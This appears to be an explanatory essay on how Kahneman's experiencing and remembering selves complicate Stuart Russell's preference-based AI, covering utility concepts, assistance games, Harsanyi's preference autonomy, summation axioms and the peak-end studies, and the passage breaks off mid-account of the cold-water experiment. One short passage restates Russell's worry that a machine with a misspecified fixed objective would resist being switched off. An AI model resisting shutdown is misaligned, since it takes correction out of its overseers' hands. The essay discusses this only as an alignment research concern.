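# The Experiencing Self and the Remembering Self as a Problem for Preference-Based AI

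## The two selves and a machine that serves preferences

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the experiencing self, which feels an experience moment by moment, from the remembering self, which judges it afterwards. Their judgements can differ. In one experiment, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90. Most then chose to repeat the longer trial, although it added 30 painful seconds to the same first 60. A machine built to satisfy their preferences would have to decide whether to give them the longer trial and so more pain.

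In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that AI systems should have no objective except to realise human preferences. He counted Kahneman's two selves among the difficulties for this proposal, because they cast doubt on the idea that each person has one set of preferences.

"Self" is a vivid word for each of two ways the same person judges an episode. The volunteer who felt the cold also looked back on it some minutes later and picked a trial to repeat.

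### What "utility" can mean

The two labels cover several different quantities, and economists have used the word "utility" for most of them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished these quantities in *Back to Bentham?*. The older meaning comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for whom utility was a matter of pleasure and pain. Modern economists mostly use the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. They dropped Bentham's sense because they held that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. They also thought such measurement was unnecessary, since a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them, and those choices already show what a measurement would.

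Kahneman and colleagues dispute both reasons, and they answer the claim about choices with an example from Paul Romer. A man with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches back his hand in obvious pain. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, and he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices therefore show no preference between the toasters, even though his experience is worse when he uses the left one.

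The example needs four terms to describe it properly. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at that moment or as physiological signs indicate it; the gasp is a crude reading. *Remembered utility* is a person's overall judgement, afterwards, of how good or bad an episode was. The amnesic has no such judgement to consult. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in choice, and for him it is equal between the toasters. *Total utility* is the value of a whole episode, which someone calculates from its instant utilities by a stated rule, usually by summing them over time. It is lower for the left-hand toaster. (Kahneman and colleagues add *predicted utility*, a person's belief about how an outcome will feel. The amnesic predicts no shock.)

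Researchers can try to measure how a moment feels, how someone rates an episode in retrospect, or what they choose, but nobody measures total utility directly. An observer calculates it using a rule for combining moments, and has to defend that rule. The experiencing self's "verdict" on a cold-water trial is therefore a figure of speech, since an observer reaches it by adding up what the volunteer felt at each moment over 60 or 90 seconds.

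In the cold-water experiment, total utility favours the short trial under the summing rule, but remembered and decision utility favoured the long one for most of the volunteers. This is a harder case than the toasters. The amnesic lacks a fact and would presumably reach to the right if someone told him about the shock, whereas the volunteers had been through both trials minutes before. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the difference between the patient and everybody else is smaller than people assume, since a person deciding whether to repeat an experience can draw only on what they remember of it.

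### Russell's three principles

Russell starts from a worry about machines with fixed objectives. If designers specify the objective wrongly, a capable machine will pursue it anyway and will have reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. In *Human Compatible* he therefore offers three principles, meant as guidance for AI researchers and not as laws for machines to obey. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The second is that it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

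Russell defines "preferences" broadly. If you could watch two films, each showing a whole future life you might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience, and then say which you preferred, your answer would express a preference in his sense. Such a preference covers everything you might care about, however far ahead. Everyday choices between half-described options are only evidence of these preferences. A volunteer's request for the longer trial is also only evidence, so a machine might in principle discount it.

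However, someone who compares a future containing the 60-second trial with an otherwise identical one containing the 90-second trial is looking back on both, which is the remembering self's position. What they felt during the trials affects their preference only to the extent that they remember it and care about it.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include inaction, commands, requests and permissions as well as choices. He needs some link between preferences and behaviour because he thinks a preference that made no difference to any real or hypothetical choice would probably be no preference at all. In this broad sense, the amnesic's behaviour already gives conflicting evidence, since his choice of toaster indicates indifference and his gasp indicates pain.

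The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff that depends on the human's preferences, written θ (theta). In the basic version, the human knows θ and the machine does not. The machine begins with a probability for each possible θ, observes the human's action a, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ). It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose the human prefers either pineapple pizza or sausage pizza, the machine starts at even odds, and it assumes that people order the pizza they prefer nine times in ten. One order of pineapple raises its confidence in "prefers pineapple" from 50 to 90 per cent. This update depends on P(a | θ), the machine's model of how someone with given preferences behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that this term depends on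 the human's whole strategy, since a human who knows that the machine is learning may act to teach it. Uncertainty about θ also gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off, because a human reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something the human does not want.

### Preferentism, hedonism and preference autonomy

Russell's proposal is a form of preferentism, the view that people's preferences alone determine what is good for them, or what a machine should bring about for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) borrowed the term from the philosophy of welfare for a cluster of assumptions they find throughout work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. One of those assumptions is that an AI system is aligned with a single user when it acts to satisfy that person's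 preferences as far as it can.

The older rival is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. In the cold-water experiment, a hedonist machine would add up the discomfort and choose 60 seconds, whatever the volunteer asked for.

The economist John Harsanyi explained why he rejected that convenience in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). He argued that people want things to be true, not merely to feel as if they were. They want real success and affection, even if an illusion would feel exactly the same. Parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness, and their own satisfaction is secondary. Often the pleasure depends on a prior desire, as when fans enjoy a victory because they already wanted their team to win. His most striking example is Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during a painful last illness because he would rather suffer than lose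 the ability to think clearly. A machine that overruled Freud to improve his hedonic total would not be serving him.

These are good arguments against the claim that nothing matters except pleasure and pain. They apply less to the cold-water trial, where the volunteers gained no knowledge or affection from the extra 30 seconds and Freud's reason for bearing pain does not apply. Kahneman and colleagues do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern everything. They confine their analysis to situations where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant standard. A short trial with nothing at stake except discomfort is plausibly one of those situations.

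Harsanyi's alternative to hedonism is the principle of preference autonomy. *Human Compatible* quotes him as saying that, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". His moral defence was that making a competent adult live by other people's values would be an unacceptable imposition. His epistemological defence was that other people cannot rationally define that adult's interests by their own preferences unless they can show that these are a superior standard, which he doubted anyone could do. Russell regards the principle as roughly consistent with his own rule that machines should serve only human preferences, and he adds that AI researchers have no business deciding what those preferences ought to be.

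Respecting autonomy in this sense does not require honouring every mistake. Harsanyi imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, believing it is the best treatment, when A would cure him and B would do nothing. Ron's *informed preference*, the preference he would have with the relevant facts and clear reasoning, is for A. Harsanyi would count that preference, so the standard is still Ron's own. The same approach resolves the case of the amnesic and his toasters.

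The cold-water result does not by itself refute Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that take almost no account of how long pain lasts deserve respect. They are challenging one familiar argument against paternalism, that people should run their own lives because they generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are sounder arguments against it. Harsanyi's principle does not depend on people being good at securing pleasant experiences for themselves, so evidence that they are bad at it does not refute the principle.

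The principle does need a single answer about what a person prefers. "Follow her own preferences" is a usable instruction if she ranks one trial above the other, whether the short or the long. If she holds both rankings, nobody can follow the instruction, and an outsider who picks one for her is doing what the principle forbids. Harsanyi's theorem has the same gap. He proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that anyone acting for a whole population should maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ. The sum has one U for each person, and the theorem does not specify which U to enter for somebody who has two.

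Assistance games make the same assumption. Researchers have extended them to humans who act irrationally or do not know their own preferences, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ between rounds, but each round still has exactly one θ. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that the vast majority of technical approaches in the papers it sampled implement some form of utility maximisation, and it criticises the field for treating each individual's preferences as the output of a single utility function.

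A preferentist can reply that the volunteers had only one preference, the one they stated, and that a record of pain is a record of feelings, not preferences. On this view, the principle remains intact and the machine chooses the longer trial. The strength of the reply depends on whether wanting to get out of the water *now* counts as a preference about the trial.

### Two conflicts that look similar

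People also conflict with themselves in other ways, and proposals that work for those conflicts may not work for the one between the experiencing and remembering selves. The most common of these other conflicts is between impulse and considered judgement. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes Harriet, who slaps ten-year-old Alice in anger and frustration and may regret it at once. He wants a machine that sees this to attribute the slap, in most cases, to anger and poor self-control rather than infer that Harriet enjoys cruelty. Harsanyi treats addiction similarly. If an addict concludes after careful thought that life would be better without the drug, and shows it by seeking medical help, then quitting is the real preference, however often the addict gives in to the urge. If the addict decides after equally careful thought to keep using the drug, then that is the real preference.

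In such cases the person has already taken a side in the conflict, or can. The cold-water volunteers, however, chose some minutes after the pain had ended, and no temptation pushed them towards the longer trial. More reflection might have changed their minds, but they showed no struggle from which a machine could learn that.

Preferences also change over the years. People often revise their views on end-of-life care, sometimes dramatically, once they are seriously ill, and doctors must then ask which set of wishes to follow. Russell asks whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time, and he lists this among the open problems of the approach in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He calls it an update when someone instead discovers what they already like, for example by tasting durian for the first time, and this poses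 no special problem for a machine. An assistance game with a new θ in each round can at least represent a person whose preferences change, but someone still has to decide whose wishes prevail when an action today affects the person of 2035.

The two verdicts on the cold water come only minutes apart and concern the same completed episode. The volunteers did not come to like cold water in between. Harsanyi dealt with changing preferences by counting only those a person has at present, but in the cold-water case the result depends on when somebody asks. When the experimenter offers a choice of trials, most volunteers prefer the longer one. If asked again 75 seconds into that trial, with the hand still under water, they would very likely prefer to take it out, since every volunteer did so quickly as soon as the experimenter allowed it.

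## Adding up moments: the experiencing self's verdict

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument for adding up someone's moments, a "psychophysical machine" that continually registers how much pleasure a person feels and traces it photographically as a curve on a moving surface. The quantity of happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal but admitted he had no proof that they were.

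Even someone who had the instrument would have to explain why they used the area under the curve, when its average height or lowest point might seem just as natural. Kahneman and colleagues argued for the area from a short list of axioms. Anyone who accepts all of them must also accept a version of Edgeworth's area.

### The axioms

The curve is a *utility profile*, which assigns a level of instant utility to each moment of an episode, with zero for a moment that is neither good nor bad. It measures time from the start of the episode, so it doesn't include the calendar date. Profiles can also be joined. If f lasts ten minutes and g lasts five, then f & g is the 15-minute profile of f followed by g, even if the two episodes were not consecutive. For a patient who has colonoscopies on two separate days, the joined profile represents the total experience of colonoscopy, without the days in between.

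Write f ≽ g when the total utility of f is at least as high as that of g, and f ~ g when the two are equal. The first three axioms are then:

1. A neutral period changes nothing: f & 0 ~ f, where 0 stands for a neutral stretch of any length.
2. Raising instant utility never lowers the total: if f(t) ≥ g(t) at every moment t, then f ≽ g.
3. Replacing a part with a better part improves the whole: if f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, and if f is strictly better than g, the joined profiles keep that strict order.

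The first axiom excludes averaging. An hour of pain at −6 followed by a neutral hour in a waiting room averages −3, so averaging would make the two hours together less bad than the painful hour alone. The third axiom excludes judging an episode by its worst moment. Suppose f reaches −6 at its worst and g reaches −8, and each is followed by the same h, which reaches −9. Judged by their worst moments, f is better than g, but the two joined episodes are equally bad.

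Kahneman and colleagues proved that, given a technical condition of continuity, the three axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

U(f) = ∫ v(f(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0. This is their Theorem 1. The function v converts each level of instant utility into a value, and the integral adds the values over time.

We can see where the integral comes from by cutting a profile into three or more pieces of equal length, each with a constant level, written as (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Under Axiom 3, a comparison between two profiles that share a beginning or an ending does not depend on the shared part, a property called *separability*. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that an ordering with this kind of independence must rank profiles by a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with one function for each piece. Under Axiom 1, a piece at level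 x surrounded by neutral pieces is worth exactly what it is worth alone, so its value is the same in any position and all the functions must be the same. Each piece therefore contributes the same function of its level, multiplied by its length, and the sum becomes an integral as the pieces get shorter.

Theorem 1 requires an observer to know only which of two moments feels better and where zero lies, not how much better one moment is than another. This leaves v open, and choosing it requires a judgement about how to trade intensity against duration. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) describes how a planner might choose v. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then −5 must get twice the value of −3.

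Axiom 4 removes this freedom. Under it, raising the level of two profiles by the same constant for equally long periods does not change their ranking, whatever the levels were before. An extra point on the scale then adds the same value at every level, so v is a straight line. By Theorem 2, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by ∫ f(t) dt, which is Edgeworth's area. Axiom 3 is not listed because it follows from the other three.

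Russell objects that no law requires anyone to sum moments, and the theorems show only what someone gives up by refusing. Kahneman and colleagues offer two ways to understand the standard. The first is that people judge past episodes all the time, much as they speak or reason, and these judgments may have rules that people can break, like the rules of grammar. The second, for economists who dislike that idea, is that total utility can be the quantity a benevolent planner would try to maximise.

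### A worked example

The table shows three invented episodes, rated on a scale where −10 is the worst pain and 0 is neutral. Episode B repeats A, then adds two minutes of milder pain. The last column uses one possible v, the negative of the squared rating, which gives extra weight to intense pain.

| Episode | Profile | Plain sum | Sum with v(u) = −u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes at −6, 1 minute at −8 | −20 | −136 |
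| B | A, then 2 minutes at −3 | −26 | −154 |
| C | 5 minutes at −5 | −25 | −125 |

Moving the minute at −8 to the start of A leaves both of its totals unchanged. Only the amount of time at each level matters, so a good ending does not improve the total. Duration matters a great deal, since C has a worse plain sum than A only because it lasts longer. That result depends on v, and the ranking of A and C reverses in the last column. Which episode is worse depends on how bad intense pain is compared with long pain, and the first three axioms do not resolve that.

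B is worse than A in both columns, and no permissible v could make B better than A. This follows from the first two axioms alone. By Axiom 1, adding two neutral minutes to A does not change the total. By Axiom 2, lowering those minutes from 0 to −3 cannot raise it. The principle that adding a painful period to an episode cannot make it better is called temporal monotonicity.

The two cold-water trials have the same structure as A and B, so ranking the longer trial lower does not depend on separability or on a scale with equal steps, which are the more controversial parts of the theory. An observer only needs to know that the last 30 seconds were below zero, not how painful they were.

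Adding up an episode that mixes pleasure and pain also requires comparing their intensities. If an activity brings ten minutes of pleasure and 50 minutes of pain, its total is positive only if the pleasure is on average more than five times as intense as the pain, after conversion by v. Someone who ignores duration could easily overlook this and remember the activity fondly. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with addicts who do not regret their addiction.

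### Measuring a moment

Kahneman and colleagues reject the old objection that nobody can measure feelings. They argue that the loudness of a noise is also a private experience, and psychologists have measured it for decades by asking people to rate sounds. The ratings rise with physical intensity in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. The same holds for ratings of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks.

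The zero point has a parallel in temperature. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The two temperatures then produce the same neutral experience, which gives a fixed point for comparison. Mitrouchev doubts that this point stays fixed over years. A person who becomes rich enough for caviar may enjoy tuna less than before, and it is hard to know whether their later "neutral" matches their earlier one. This is a serious problem for adding up a life, but a small one for comparing two trials in the same hour. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the scale is unlikely to stay constant between, for example, infancy and adulthood.

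The most direct method is to ask people during the experience. Viewers of short films moved a sliding knob to show how pleasant or unpleasant each moment was, and colonoscopy patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds. Being asked had little or no effect on how people later judged the episode. Observers can also provide the ratings. For 53 of the patients, someone in the room estimated the discomfort each minute instead. A summary of those estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, compared with 0.67 for patients who had reported their own pain.

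People can't report their feelings continuously with a knob outside the clinic, so experience sampling uses a device that beeps at intervals, and the person records how they feel each time. The day reconstruction method is cheaper, because people go back over the previous day episode by episode and rate how they felt in each. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered it as a possible basis for economic appraisal in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*. The method relies on memory, so part of the record comes from the remembering self. Kahneman and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for retrospective reports in general, which is to ask separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, and have the researcher multiply the two.

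### Can a machine read the moment?

Phones and wristbands come closest to Edgeworth's instrument, because they record all day without anyone having to answer questions. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected sensor data from 282 students at a Korean university over three annual waves of about four weeks each. The students carried their own Android phones, wore Fitbits and answered 53,139 prompts about how they felt, around seven on each day they took part. To see how much the sensor data revealed about feeling, the researchers trained models to predict from it whether a person's *valence*, the pleasantness of their mood, was high or low at a given prompt.

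Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best average score was 0.60 when the models had trained on the same students' earlier days, 0.58 for students they had not seen, and 0.54 for a different year's group. Stress was slightly easier to predict within the same students, at 0.63, but predictions across years were close to guessing.

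Small controlled studies report much better results. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, a systematic review, includes a study by Chen and Lee in which models identified the stress of 30 students with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. The students solved Sudoku puzzles in three staged situations and rated their stress once for each. With so few labels and such distinct situations, a model can do well by recognising which situation a student is in. Ordinary days rarely divide into such distinct situations, which probably explains much of the gap.

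Commercial stress scores are also a poor substitute for self-report. The scoping review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes a study by Van der Mee and colleagues in which a Garmin watch's stress score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with highly aroused negative moods, which are the ones one would most want to detect in a painful episode. In another study in the review, by Rosenbach and colleagues, heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress, and the Garmin score was only marginally useful.

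Text works better. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 short texts in which American service workers described how they felt. The model's estimates correlated 0.67 with the writers' own ratings of valence and 0.55 with their ratings of *arousal*, how activated they felt. Newer models may well do better. But the texts were answers to the question "How are you feeling?", and almost half were lists of feeling words. The model was converting one report of a feeling into another, which is useful but very different from detecting a feeling that nobody has mentioned.

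The text added little to predictions of how a mood would change next. The team's best system used only the writers' recent ratings and a learned profile of each person, and its predictions correlated 0.68 with actual changes in both valence and arousal. Asking people now and then how they feel may therefore be a better way for a machine to track their moods than reading everything they write.

Such predictions still do not provide a total. Zhang and colleagues defined "high" and "low" relative to the median of the ratings used in training, so half of a miserable month would count as high. Computing the integral requires knowing which moments are better than neutral, which a median split does not show. This is a large obstacle for a long record of someone's life. The cold-water case is much easier, since a machine would only have to establish that the last 30 seconds hurt, which it could do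 by asking the person.

### Does the order of events matter?

Separability looks plainly wrong when one thinks about events, because their order seems to matter a lot. In Mitrouchev's example, John plays football and has a beer. If the game comes first, he rates it 6, partly because he looks forward to the beer, and he rates the beer 7 as a reward for his effort, for a total of 13. If the beer comes first, he rates it 5 and the game −3, because he is running with a full stomach, for a total of 2.

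Kahneman and colleagues had anticipated this kind of case. They note that the appeal of a strenuous afternoon walk, relative to a book, depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer. They answer that profiles consist of instant utilities, not events, and that an instant utility already includes the effect of earlier or expected events on how the moment feels. In John's case, swapping the events changes the utilities from 6 and 7 to 5 and −3. The axiom requires only that a 6 followed by a 7 is as good as a 7 followed by a 6, which the example does not contradict.

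Mitrouchev reports that Kahneman later made the same point with two prizes. Someone unexpectedly wins $500, then $10,000, and then dies suddenly. This order is better than the reverse because $500 is more enjoyable before the larger win than after it. But Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care about the order if we know only that the person had two pleasures just before death, one much greater than the other. Mitrouchev finds the role of death in the story unclear and proposes also requiring that episodes be far enough apart in time that one does not affect how the other feels.

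The distance condition has the more practical role of identifying when a planner can rearrange events without changing how they feel. The axiom does not need this condition, because it concerns feelings whose levels are already known.

The reply still makes planning harder. A planner cannot add up entries from a fixed list such as "beer, 7", because the beer rates a 7 only after a game. Someone has to measure or predict the feelings in the order they will occur. Order also slightly affects the cold-water choice. A volunteer who repeats the longer trial now expects the water to become less painful near the end, and that expectation might make the first 60 seconds easier to bear. The comparison is exact for the two trials the volunteers had completed, but it holds for the repeat only if the expectation makes little difference.

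The reply also does not cover every kind of order. People may care whether their lives get better or worse over time, even if the direction never affects how any moment feels. Instant utility cannot include a concern that nobody feels at any instant, so a person with that concern has a reason to reject Axiom 3. It is hard to see, though, how the concern would apply to 90 seconds of cold water.

### Equal weight for every moment

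The integral also gives a minute of pain the same weight whenever it occurs, a property called *time neutrality*. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, because someone deciding at a particular date cares more about what is near. Kahneman and colleagues argue that this reason does not apply to total utility, which is calculated from the entire profile, so the date of the calculation is irrelevant. Discounting favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive habits, and equal weights remove that bias.

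Mitrouchev objects that people can have personal reasons for weighting moments unequally. A man feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and he may think that the evening should count for more. This example gives the objection little support, because the 7 already includes his enjoyment of the cat, and extra weight for evenings would count that enjoyment twice. If he values time with the cat beyond what he feels, he has a reason to care about something other than feeling, and that reason doesn't depend on the time of day.

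Mitrouchev also presents the best-known argument on the other side, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any future pain on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit held that the day of the week is no reason for this preference, and that being more than a year away is no reason to discount a pain either. He accepted that a person can have good reasons to choose the greater pain, such as penance or a wish to become tougher. Mitrouchev asks whether a desire always needs a reason.

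People disagree about this in practice. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that individuals differed extensively in their preferences about pleasant and unpleasant experiences, their reasons for those preferences, and their willingness to trade them off. A machine using equal weights would therefore apply a standard that some of its users do not share, although this disagreement does not show that Parfit was wrong.

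Even with unequal weights, the extra pain in the longer cold-water trial lowers the total, as long as the last 30 seconds get some positive weight and the weights on the first 60 seconds stay the same.

### Slices of life and the separate value judgement

All of this assumes that one can separate an episode from the rest of a life and evaluate it alone. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, doubts that this is often possible. A party, for example, starts to affect someone's feelings when the invitation arrives, and the memory of it may affect them for the rest of their life. An episode has what Read calls *personal independence* if it could be added to a life without changing any other episode. He could not think of a real example, and painful colonoscopies certainly did not qualify. One can evaluate a longer period to include more of the after-effects, but some will always be left out unless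 that period is the whole life.

This is a good objection to treating the total for an episode as its complete contribution to a life. But in a choice between two episodes, the after-effects matter only if they differ enough to reverse the result. With a colonoscopy they could, since a bad memory may keep a patient away from a later examination that would find a cancer. Remembering one cold-water trial rather than the other is unlikely to have such consequences, although recalling an unpleasant trial can itself be unpleasant.

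Read also asks whether the measurement is *comprehensive*, meaning that it captures everything a person feels at the moment. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. And a complete record of feeling might still omit what a person cares about. Read's example is the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life without reward. His total may have been lower than a contented, unremarkable man's, but he might still have chosen the life he had.

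Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that their theory covers van Gogh. It applies to outcomes for which a separate value judgement makes experience the standard, a set that they write "does not include all human outcomes, but it is certainly not empty." Read suspects that the set may be empty or very small, at least until someone can measure a whole life. Bentham founded his philosophy on this judgement, whereas Kahneman and colleagues leave it to be made case by case. Their axioms cannot supply it, because they cover only how to add up feelings that have already been recorded. Someone must first decide that discomfort is what matters in 60 or 90 seconds of cold water, and a preferentist would have to find that decision among the volunteer's own preferences.

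## Peaks, endings and neglected duration: the remembering self's verdict

Remembered utility is much easier to obtain than total utility, because a researcher can ask people how good or bad an experience was overall, and most answer at once. In the early 1990s, Kahneman and several collaborators studied how people arrive at that answer and found that a very simple formula predicted it fairly well.

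### The peak-end rule

The formula is

R ≈ (u_peak + u_end) / 2,

where R is the remembered utility of an episode, u_peak is the instant utility of its most intense moment, and u_end is the instant utility at or near its end. This is the peak-end rule. In a painful episode the most intense moment is the worst one. Researchers vary in what they count as the end, from the last ten seconds of a short film to the last three minutes of a medical procedure.

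The formula has no term for time. *Duration neglect* is the finding that, once the peak and the end are accounted for, an episode's length has little or no effect on how people judge it afterwards. Length can still affect the memory indirectly if a long ordeal wears people down and so makes its worst moment and its end more painful.

In the previous section's worked example, episode A was the least bad of the three by plain sum. By the peak-end rule it is the worst, at −8. Episode B, which adds two minutes at −3 to A, scores −5.5, and episode C, which stays at −5 throughout, scores −5.

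In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole episode by a representative moment they build from it, which is more like a collage than a memory of one instant. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) borrow the novelist Milan Kundera's comparison that memory makes photographs, not films. A few photographs can show how bad something was, but not how long it went on. Rats may form similar memories, since their fear after repeated electric shocks depends on the shocks' strength but not their duration.

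The first evidence came from judgements of other people's discomfort. Varey and Kahneman showed participants short series of discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone enduring, for example, a loud drilling noise. The peak and final ratings together accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in how bad participants thought each episode was, and its length accounted for only 3 per cent more. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. The peak-end rule predicts this, since the peak and final ratings average 6 in the longer series and 8 in the shorter one. But the participants were reading numbers, and they might have judged their own pain differently.

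### Films and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore had 32 students watch film clips and report their own feelings. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a short version and another about three times as long, and each student saw half the clips short and half long. None of the clips had a plot, so the longer version was mostly more of the same. The students used the sliding knob during each clip and afterwards marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

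The sum of peak and end correlated 0.78 with the overall judgement for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. (*Back to Bentham?* gives the first figure as 0.77.) Length correlated only 0.13 and 0.25 with the judgement. The unpleasant clips became more distressing as they went on, which explains the 0.25. With peak and end held constant, the correlations with length fell to 0.06 and −0.02.

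For two of the pleasant clips, a puppy with a flower and waves on a beach, students who saw the long version gave a slightly lower overall rating than those who saw the short one. Yet their average knob setting stayed positive throughout the waves clip and until almost the end of the puppy clip. The extra pleasure apparently led students to remember the clips less favorably, although only 16 students saw each version and the differences were small.

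These results support duration neglect better than they support the exact peak-end formula. For the unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted the judgement better than the peak and end together (0.76 against 0.69), and the end added almost nothing once the peak was known. Those clips mostly got steadily worse, so the worst moment usually came near the end, and the study could hardly separate the effect of the peak from that of the end.

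In a second study, 96 students ranked the clips for a videotape that other people would watch. The instructions for the unpleasant clips were to minimize the overall unpleasantness for most viewers, which is close to asking for a ranking by total unpleasantness. Length still mattered little. Its correlation with the rankings of these clips was 0.24 for students who knew about the task beforehand and 0.12 for those who ranked from memory. *Back to Bentham?* describes the rankings as "entirely unaffected by duration", which is too strong, because both correlations were statistically significant.

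Medical procedures can last much longer than film clips, and patients may have to repeat them. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument, and lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, with an average of 23. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average of their minute-by-minute ratings, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

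A correlation near zero could be misleading if the longer examinations were also gentler, but that seems unlikely. In a later, larger group of colonoscopy patients, average pain intensity had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure. Longer examinations therefore generally meant more total pain, yet patients did not remember them as worse. Their doctors' judgements of whether a patient should have received more anaesthetic also had a correlation of only 0.05 with the length of the procedure.

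### A gentler ending, by random assignment

The colonoscopy correlations do not show that changing the end of an episode changes the memory of it. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether it does in a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what had come before. Staff opened a sealed envelope with the instruction only in the final stage of the procedure, so it could not influence how they carried out the earlier stages. The patients did not know which group they were in. The extended procedures lasted about a minute longer on average.

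| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory is modest but convincing, and about the size the rule predicts. In the table's group averages, the peak-end average is 5.3 for the standard procedure and 4.85 for the extended one, which is 0.45 lower. Remembered discomfort was 0.5 lower.

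The effect on behaviour is much less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference between return rates of 48 and 53 per cent could easily be due to chance. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval from 2 to 96 per cent. The gain was concentrated among patients who were otherwise unlikely to come back: 43 per cent of them returned after the extended procedure, compared with 32 per cent after the standard one. The trial is weak evidence that a slightly better memory brings some people back for a useful examination.

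### Sixty seconds or ninety

Unlike the patients in the trial, the volunteers in the cold-water experiment each experienced both versions and then chose between them. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, recruited 32 male students at the University of California and told them that the study was about differences in how people feel discomfort in the left and right hand. They told them to expect three trials.

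In the short trial, a volunteer held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps gradually warmed the water to about 15°C. Water at 15°C is still painful, but for most people distinctly less so. Half the volunteers had the short trial first. Throughout both trials, all the volunteers rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 by turning a dial that controlled a row of lights. After each trial they spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire.

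The experimenter then asked the volunteers which trial they wanted to repeat as the third. She also asked which they would choose if someone paid them to come back the next day, and the researchers replaced two people whose answers differed. The third trial never took place, but the volunteers expected it when they chose.

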